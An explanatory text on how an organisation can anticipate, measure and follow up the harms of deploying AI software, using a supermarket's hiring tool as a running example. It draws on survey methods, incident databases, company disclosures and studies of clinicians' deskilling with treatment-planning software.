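Weighting cannot make up for a group's complete absence from the sample. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so if nobody from the group took part, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero.

Suppose the company finds that 20% of its workforce comes from an agency and never received the survey. Office staff make up another 30%, and the company's own warehouse staff make up the remaining 50%. If 20% of the office staff and 50% of the company's own warehouse staff are concerned, together they are (0.3 × 20%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 31% of the workforce. The total stays at 31% if no agency workers are concerned and rises to 51% if all of them are.

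Reweighting the answers from office and warehouse staff to fill the gap would give a figure of about 39%. This method relies on the assumption that agency workers think like the average of everyone else, although they may be easier to fire. Without that assumption, the result is a range from 31% to 51%. A few dozen answers from agency workers would narrow that range more than another thousand from office staff.

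The Stanford survey left out some workers by design. It covered only occupations that mainly involve computers, and Prolific participants had to spend at least a quarter of their work on a computer or mobile device. Weighting could make the sample more like the country's computer-using workforce, but it couldn't show what warehouse pickers think. Using accountants' answers in place of theirs would be a guess.

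The way researchers define the group leaves some people out. For their interviews with secondary stakeholders, Ajmani and colleagues recruited 12 people who had been AI researchers, developers, advocates or data contributors in the previous two years, three for each role. They advertised in places such as researchers' chat groups and moderators' forums. Someone whose data trains a system without their knowledge would be unlikely to answer such an advertisement. Similarly, a survey of current staff and applicants gives no weight to the supermarket's former cashiers.

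### When a small percentage matters

Prevalence helps a company decide which fixes would benefit the most people, but low prevalence is a poor reason to dismiss a severe harm. If 0.5% of the supermarket's 40,000 applicants expect their screen reader to fail on the questionnaire's sliders, 200 people expect to be unable to apply.

A survey of 400 people would include two of those 200 on average and have a 13% chance of including none, in which case a result of 0% would look like good news. One blind applicant's account, followed by an hour of testing with a screen reader, is much better evidence about whether the form works.

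The share of people who expect a harm can also be far smaller than the share who would suffer it. For example, perhaps only one engineer at the vendor knows that the software misreads questionnaires completed in Polish. If she reported this in a survey of everyone involved, the share of respondents mentioning the problem would round to zero, even though it affects every applicant who answers in Polish.

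The supermarket can't afford to address every disaster that someone imagines, and a rule that ignored prevalence would give one far-fetched story the same priority as a problem thousands of people describe. The team can instead check how a harm would happen before it looks at the percentage of people who raised it. If the harm is severe and each step is plausible, the team tests the weakest step. If the sliders work with the common screen readers, it can record the result and move on. If they don't, the supermarket should replace them before the launch, even if only one person in the study mentioned them.

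## Whether the expected harms occur

Suppose the supermarket launches its hiring software and, a year later, the board asks whether the harms people warned about have occurred. The team can answer only if, before the launch, it made a dated list of anticipated harms that nobody could edit afterwards and set a rule for deciding when an observed harm matches one on the list. It must also have observed the same system for the whole year.

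### Scoring the list

Imagine that the list contains 20 harms. During the year the team observes 12 harms, 8 of which were on the list.

- Share of expectations that came true: 8 ÷ 20 = 40%
- Share of realised harms that people had foreseen: 8 ÷ 12 ≈ 67%

The interviewers asked what could happen, not what would, so many items on the list were never predictions and the first figure makes the interviews look worse than they were. The second figure better measures whether the interviews found the harms that mattered, but it is easy to inflate. A list of 200 harms would cover almost anything that went wrong and be useless to the board. The team should therefore report both figures and describe the four harms that nobody foresaw, since one of them may be worse than the other eleven combined.

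The 40% figure also counts harms that the supermarket prevented as false alarms. If the supermarket replaced the questionnaire's sliders after the blind applicant's warning, that warning now counts as a mistake. Suppose the supermarket acted on five of the 12 expected harms that the team didn't observe. If all five would otherwise have occurred, 13 of the 20 expectations were right (65%), and people had foreseen 13 of 17 harms (76%). If none of the five would have occurred, the original figures don't change. Preventing harms lowers the share of expectations counted as right, which would be 0% for a company that prevented every harm on its list and highest for one that ignored every warning.

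Testing can settle some of these cases. The team can try the old questionnaire with a screen reader, or run invented CVs through the version of the software that marked down career gaps. It is harder to reconstruct what managers would have done under a rule that the supermarket changed before the launch. The team should therefore give each harm a status instead of simply ticking it off:

| Status after a year | Example | How to count it |
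|---|---|---|
| Occurred | Carers get fewer interviews | As a correct expectation |
| Prevented | Screen-reader users can't apply | Separately, with the evidence that it would have occurred |
| Looked for and not found | Managers share applicants' answers with colleagues | As a false alarm, so far |
| Not checked, or too early to tell | Rejected applicants stop applying anywhere | Not at all |

### How the matching rule changes the score

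Suppose the list of expected harms includes carers losing interviews, and the team finds that people who took time off for cancer treatment are losing them for the same reason. The team could count this as an unforeseen harm under a strict matching rule, or as a correct expectation under a loose one. It should write the rule before seeing the observations and have two people apply it independently.

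How often incidents match disclosed risks depends on the matching rule. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), using language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and afterwards. In 50% of these incidents, no company involved disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next report. Matching by seven broad domains instead of 24 types lowered the figure to 42%, and accepting any disclosed AI harm as a match lowered it to 26%.

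A company's disclosures can also match later incidents by luck, especially if it discloses many kinds of risk. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, 1,000 times. On average, the shuffled incidents matched earlier disclosures 45% of the time, the same as the real ones, so the overall match rate is not evidence that companies foresaw the risks.

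Companies had disclosed the relevant risk before 62% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, compared with 54% expected by chance. For harms to society, such as disinformation, they had done so in 1% of cases, compared with 29% expected by chance, a gap too large to be explained by luck. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose harms that could cost them money, which is what investors want to know about.

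The supermarket could similarly compare its 12 observed harms with a list another team drew up for different software, such as a hospital's scheduling system. If that list matched seven of the 12, the eight matched by the supermarket's own list would be much less impressive.

### Looking for a direct test

No published study seems to have listed the harms people expected from one AI system and then compared that list with what happened, though such a study may exist in a specialist journal or a company's files.

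The nearest comparison is a non-AI study from a British cancer hospital. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a method in which a team goes through a process step by step, lists what could fail, and scores each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. Two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers used about 30 hours of staff time to agree on 36 possible failures in lung radiotherapy. Staff had reported 38 incidents involving this treatment over two years, and the list missed 13 of them (34%).

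Nine of the 13 were delays or problems with appointment times. The team included no patients, and a patient might have thought of the waiting first.

The team may have remembered some failures rather than predicted them, because the service was already running, the incidents dated from 2017 to 2019, and a physicist had drafted the list partly from old risk assessments. Hospitals had already used the method for some time when *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data*, an earlier radiotherapy study, noted that apparently nobody had compared such a list with real incidents.

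Some studies of AI in hospitals have collected part of the data needed to test whether expected harms occur. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, studied software that checks chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. They held 11 interviews with staff at five sites before the software arrived and 23 afterwards, and spoke to six people both times. But they wanted to understand how staff experienced the software, so they grouped the answers by theme and did not score them.

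Staff were concerned that the software might flag too many X-rays as abnormal, leading to more people being sent for CT scans. The hospitals could easily have checked this by counting scans before and after they introduced the software. A randomised trial was running at the same sites, but it would probably miss this effect. It compared days when the software moved urgent X-rays to the front of the queue with days when it didn't, and staff could see the software's findings on both kinds of day.

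*User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings* also reports measurements from before and after the deployment of an AI search tool. These covered satisfaction, helpfulness and speed, but not harms.

### A year with planning software in a cancer clinic

The evidence is better on how people's accounts of harm change once a system is in use. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied treatment-planning software during its first 12 months of routine use at a five-site North American hospital system. The software, which they call RadPlan, proposes a radiation dose plan that clinicians can review and adjust.

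The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, who draw up the treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which people thought aloud while using RadPlan.

By the hospital's usual measures, RadPlan was a success. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. One administrator said, "These numbers are gold." Over the same months, the clinicians described a growing problem:

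| Month of use | What participants reported |
|---|---|
| 2 | Mostly faster work, with a few worries about "shortcuts creeping in" |
| 3 | Fading intuition, and unease about accepting RadPlan's first suggestion without understanding it |
| 5 or 6 (the paper gives both) | Signs in the records that colleagues were approving plans too quickly |
| 8 | More explicit worries about their professional identity |
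| 9 | Slower planning by hand, according to at least three dosimetrists |
| 11 | Doubts about the future of the profession |

One senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." A dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. People first called RadPlan a "teammate" or an "assistant", but later they feared becoming "rubber stampers". If the researchers had asked only in month 2, they would have recorded that the system was popular and that people had a few minor worries about it.

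The evidence that clinicians lost skills is weaker than the evidence that they felt they were losing them. The researchers asked "a couple" of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI. The dosimetrists took longer than they used to, but the paper gives no timings from before RadPlan. The interviewers also asked how sharp people's intuition felt, so some of the answers were prompted. The workshops brought many of the same people together repeatedly, so the idea of rusting may have spread among participants. The paper's labelling is also inconsistent, since it quotes physicists P13 and P14 but its list of physicists ends at P12.

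The researchers also responded to clinicians' concerns during the study by adding a display that showed who had changed a plan, when and why. Participants said that seeing colleagues overrule RadPlan helped them avoid following it blindly. The later answers are therefore about a different system from the earlier ones, and the decline might have been worse without the display.

The study makes a good case that this harm is conceivable and explains how it can arise, but it does not test a forecast. The first interviews and workshop took place in month 2, after deployment, so there is no earlier record of what staff expected. Ehsan and colleagues write that some participants had expected negative effects. But people often believe afterwards that they knew something all along, so expectations recorded after the event can't be checked for accuracy as forecasts.

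### What the clinicians wished someone had asked

At the third workshop, participants drafted questions that they wished someone had asked before the hospital deployed RadPlan. These concerned their craft, keeping up their skills and how much room they would have to make their own decisions. Later workshops developed them into a longer set, which included:

- Which parts of the work give it meaning, and what would be lost if software did them?
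- Which skills could fade, and what practice would keep them sharp?
- How will people notice that they have started to trust the system too much?
- What will happen to the time that the system saves?
- How can someone overrule the system or switch it off without penalty?
- Who is accountable when an automated decision causes harm?

Staff could have discussed all of these questions before seeing RadPlan, because most of them are about their own work. A general question about risks might not have led to the same answers, since most participants were still thinking about speed in month 2. The supermarket could ask a store manager, without naming a harm, "What do you notice in an application now that you might stop looking for if you had a ranking?"

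### Incident records as a check

The supermarket can also compare its list with public records of harm from similar systems. A match shows that the harm has happened somewhere, but the lack of one shows very little, because harms can go unrecorded for several reasons.

The most obvious filter is news coverage. The databases behind the comparison by Allmendinger and colleagues rely on it, so they overrepresent incidents involving large companies in English-speaking countries. The comparison also excluded 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents collected because they involved no company registered with the SEC. This leaves out companies that don't sell shares to the public, along with the people their systems harm. The companies in the comparison reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

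Harms to workers are hard to find even in databases that contain them. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) describes searches of two databases in August 2024. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor listed 600 incidents affecting workers in the United States since January 2023, but it classed 35% of them as future threats. A team that checked the harms it expected against these entries would partly be comparing its expectations with other people's. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, and Ledford found 57 relevant incidents among 721 by searching for keywords and reading the reports.

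The mix of industries in the records also depends on what journalists write about. Ledford warns that entertainment is probably overrepresented, partly because the Hollywood strikes received so much coverage. Journalists are less likely to report on software cutting a cashier's hours than on a studio wanting to copy an actor's face.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) searched the AI Incident Database earlier, for *No Simple Fix*, and found 71 incidents in which employers or platforms had harmed workers. That is more than Ledford found, although the database was smaller then. The definitions differed, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan counted content creators and small businesses that depend on a platform as workers. Most of their incidents had become public because workers went to the media, and they point out that workers in insecure jobs may know fewer journalists than professionals do. They also didn't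 count the loss of skills as a harm, so the decline that the cancer clinicians described wouldn't appear in their data.

A record may also include too little about the cause to show whether two harms match. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the same database and found official responses to only 48. It cites critics who say that the news reports usually lack technical detail. The supermarket may therefore learn that another chain's software rejected good applicants, but not whether career gaps contributed.

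### What people complain about on Reddit

Social media can reveal harms that journalists never hear about. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) started with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms, then built a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from those posts.

Several subcategories concern work. Gig workers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms, and job applicants about automated interviews that gave no reasons for a rejection. A growing share of posts were about exaggerated claims of what AI can do. Many of these described executives who ordered staff to use AI and left them to correct its mistakes without support. One person wrote, "They don't understand the limits of the technology at the moment."

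Reddit posts can also reveal a harm quickly. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over AI companions that a company had changed or withdrawn, and the number of these posts rose within days of such changes. None of the expert taxonomies that Rowe and colleagues reviewed had a direct equivalent of this harm. But the Reddit taxonomy lacked three of the 24 categories in one expert taxonomy, including concentration of power. People mostly write about what happens to them, and few can trace a change in society to a particular product.

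When researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model had selected, 30% did not describe an AI harm. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts would be irrelevant, although a later sorting step was meant to remove some of them. The collection also includes fears as well as actual harms, because the researchers kept posts about hypothetical harms if the writer was clearly distressed. They leave it to future work to determine whether such fears predict real harms.

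Reddit users are more likely than the general population to be young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues say their taxonomy probably underrepresents harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. Rejected applicants who don't know that AI was involved also can't complain about it on Reddit.

| Source | What it can show | Whose harms it tends to leave out |
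|---|---|---|
| Company filings | Risks that a company told investors about | The public, and people harmed by unlisted companies |
| Incident databases | Harms that have happened at least once, if the entry isn't a future threat | People without access to journalists, and people whose harm builds up slowly |
| Reddit | New complaints, within days | People who don't use Reddit or don't know that AI affected them |

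The supermarket cannot learn from any of these sources how often its own software causes a harm. To find out, the team needs the software's records, complaints from applicants and further interviews.

### Asking the same people again

The cancer clinicians' answers changed so much over the year that a single follow-up would mislead. First impressions can be too favourable. In the clinical trial *From Tool to Teammate*, the share of clinicians open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after they had tried the tool. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* acknowledges that interviews during early use can't show how opinions change over a longer period.

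The supermarket could use this schedule:

| When | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Before the launch | Saves the dated list. Asks managers to choose whom to interview from 20 anonymised applications, without the software, and records their choices, reasons and time |
| Month 1 | Asks about practical problems, such as forms that don't work |
| Month 3 | Asks what people have stopped doing since the launch |
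| Month 6 | Repeats the interviews and gives managers 20 similar applications, again without the software |
| Month 12 | Repeats both, then scores the list |
| Every year, and after a major update | Starts a new dated list and repeats the interviews |

The exercise with 20 applications would give the supermarket the baseline that the RadPlan study lacked. If managers take much longer after six months, or overlook good applicants they would once have noticed, the team will have evidence beyond the managers' own reports that a skill is fading. A few managers in shops that don't have the software yet should do the same exercise, in case the second set of applications is harder.

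Each interview should begin with an open question, such as "What has changed since we last spoke?", before the interviewer reads out the person's earlier answers and asks which came true. Reading them out first would prompt people to defend what they had said.

The team should also try to reach people who have left, including any manager who resigned over the software. It needs new applicants in every round, because those it interviewed before the launch can say whether they still apply for jobs but may never have used the finished questionnaire.

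### Signs that should trigger a review

Some harms shouldn't wait for the next interview. One of the cancer clinicians set a personal limit: after approving three cases in a row without proper checking, the clinician would review a case with the AI switched off. The supermarket could set similar limits for its software (the numbers are invented):

| Sign | What happens next |
|---|---|
| One credible report that someone can't complete the application | The team tests the form the same day and offers another way to apply |
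| A manager invites only people from the top five for ten vacancies in a row | A second person reads a random sample of the lower-ranked applications |
| Managers typically spend less than a minute on a ranking | The team watches how they use it and asks what they no longer check |
| The share of people who give up halfway rises by a fifth | The team phones some of them |
| Two people in one round of interviews name a harm that isn't on the list | The team checks whether it has occurred elsewhere |
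| Three months pass without a complaint | The team checks that applicants can find and use the complaints form |

The team should set these limits before the launch and name the person who has to act on each one, because afterwards the people who bought the software will have a reason to decide that any number is acceptable. Managers should also know what the software records about them and be assured that nobody will use it to judge their performance. Otherwise they may leave a ranking open without reading it so that the software records a longer review.

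The people who review a system also need the power to end its use. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024), a workbook for project teams, includes an activity in which they read feedback from people affected by a deployed system and decide whether to update or withdraw the system. The supermarket can realistically withdraw its system only while its managers can still choose applicants without a ranking, which is another reason to repeat the exercise with 20 applications.
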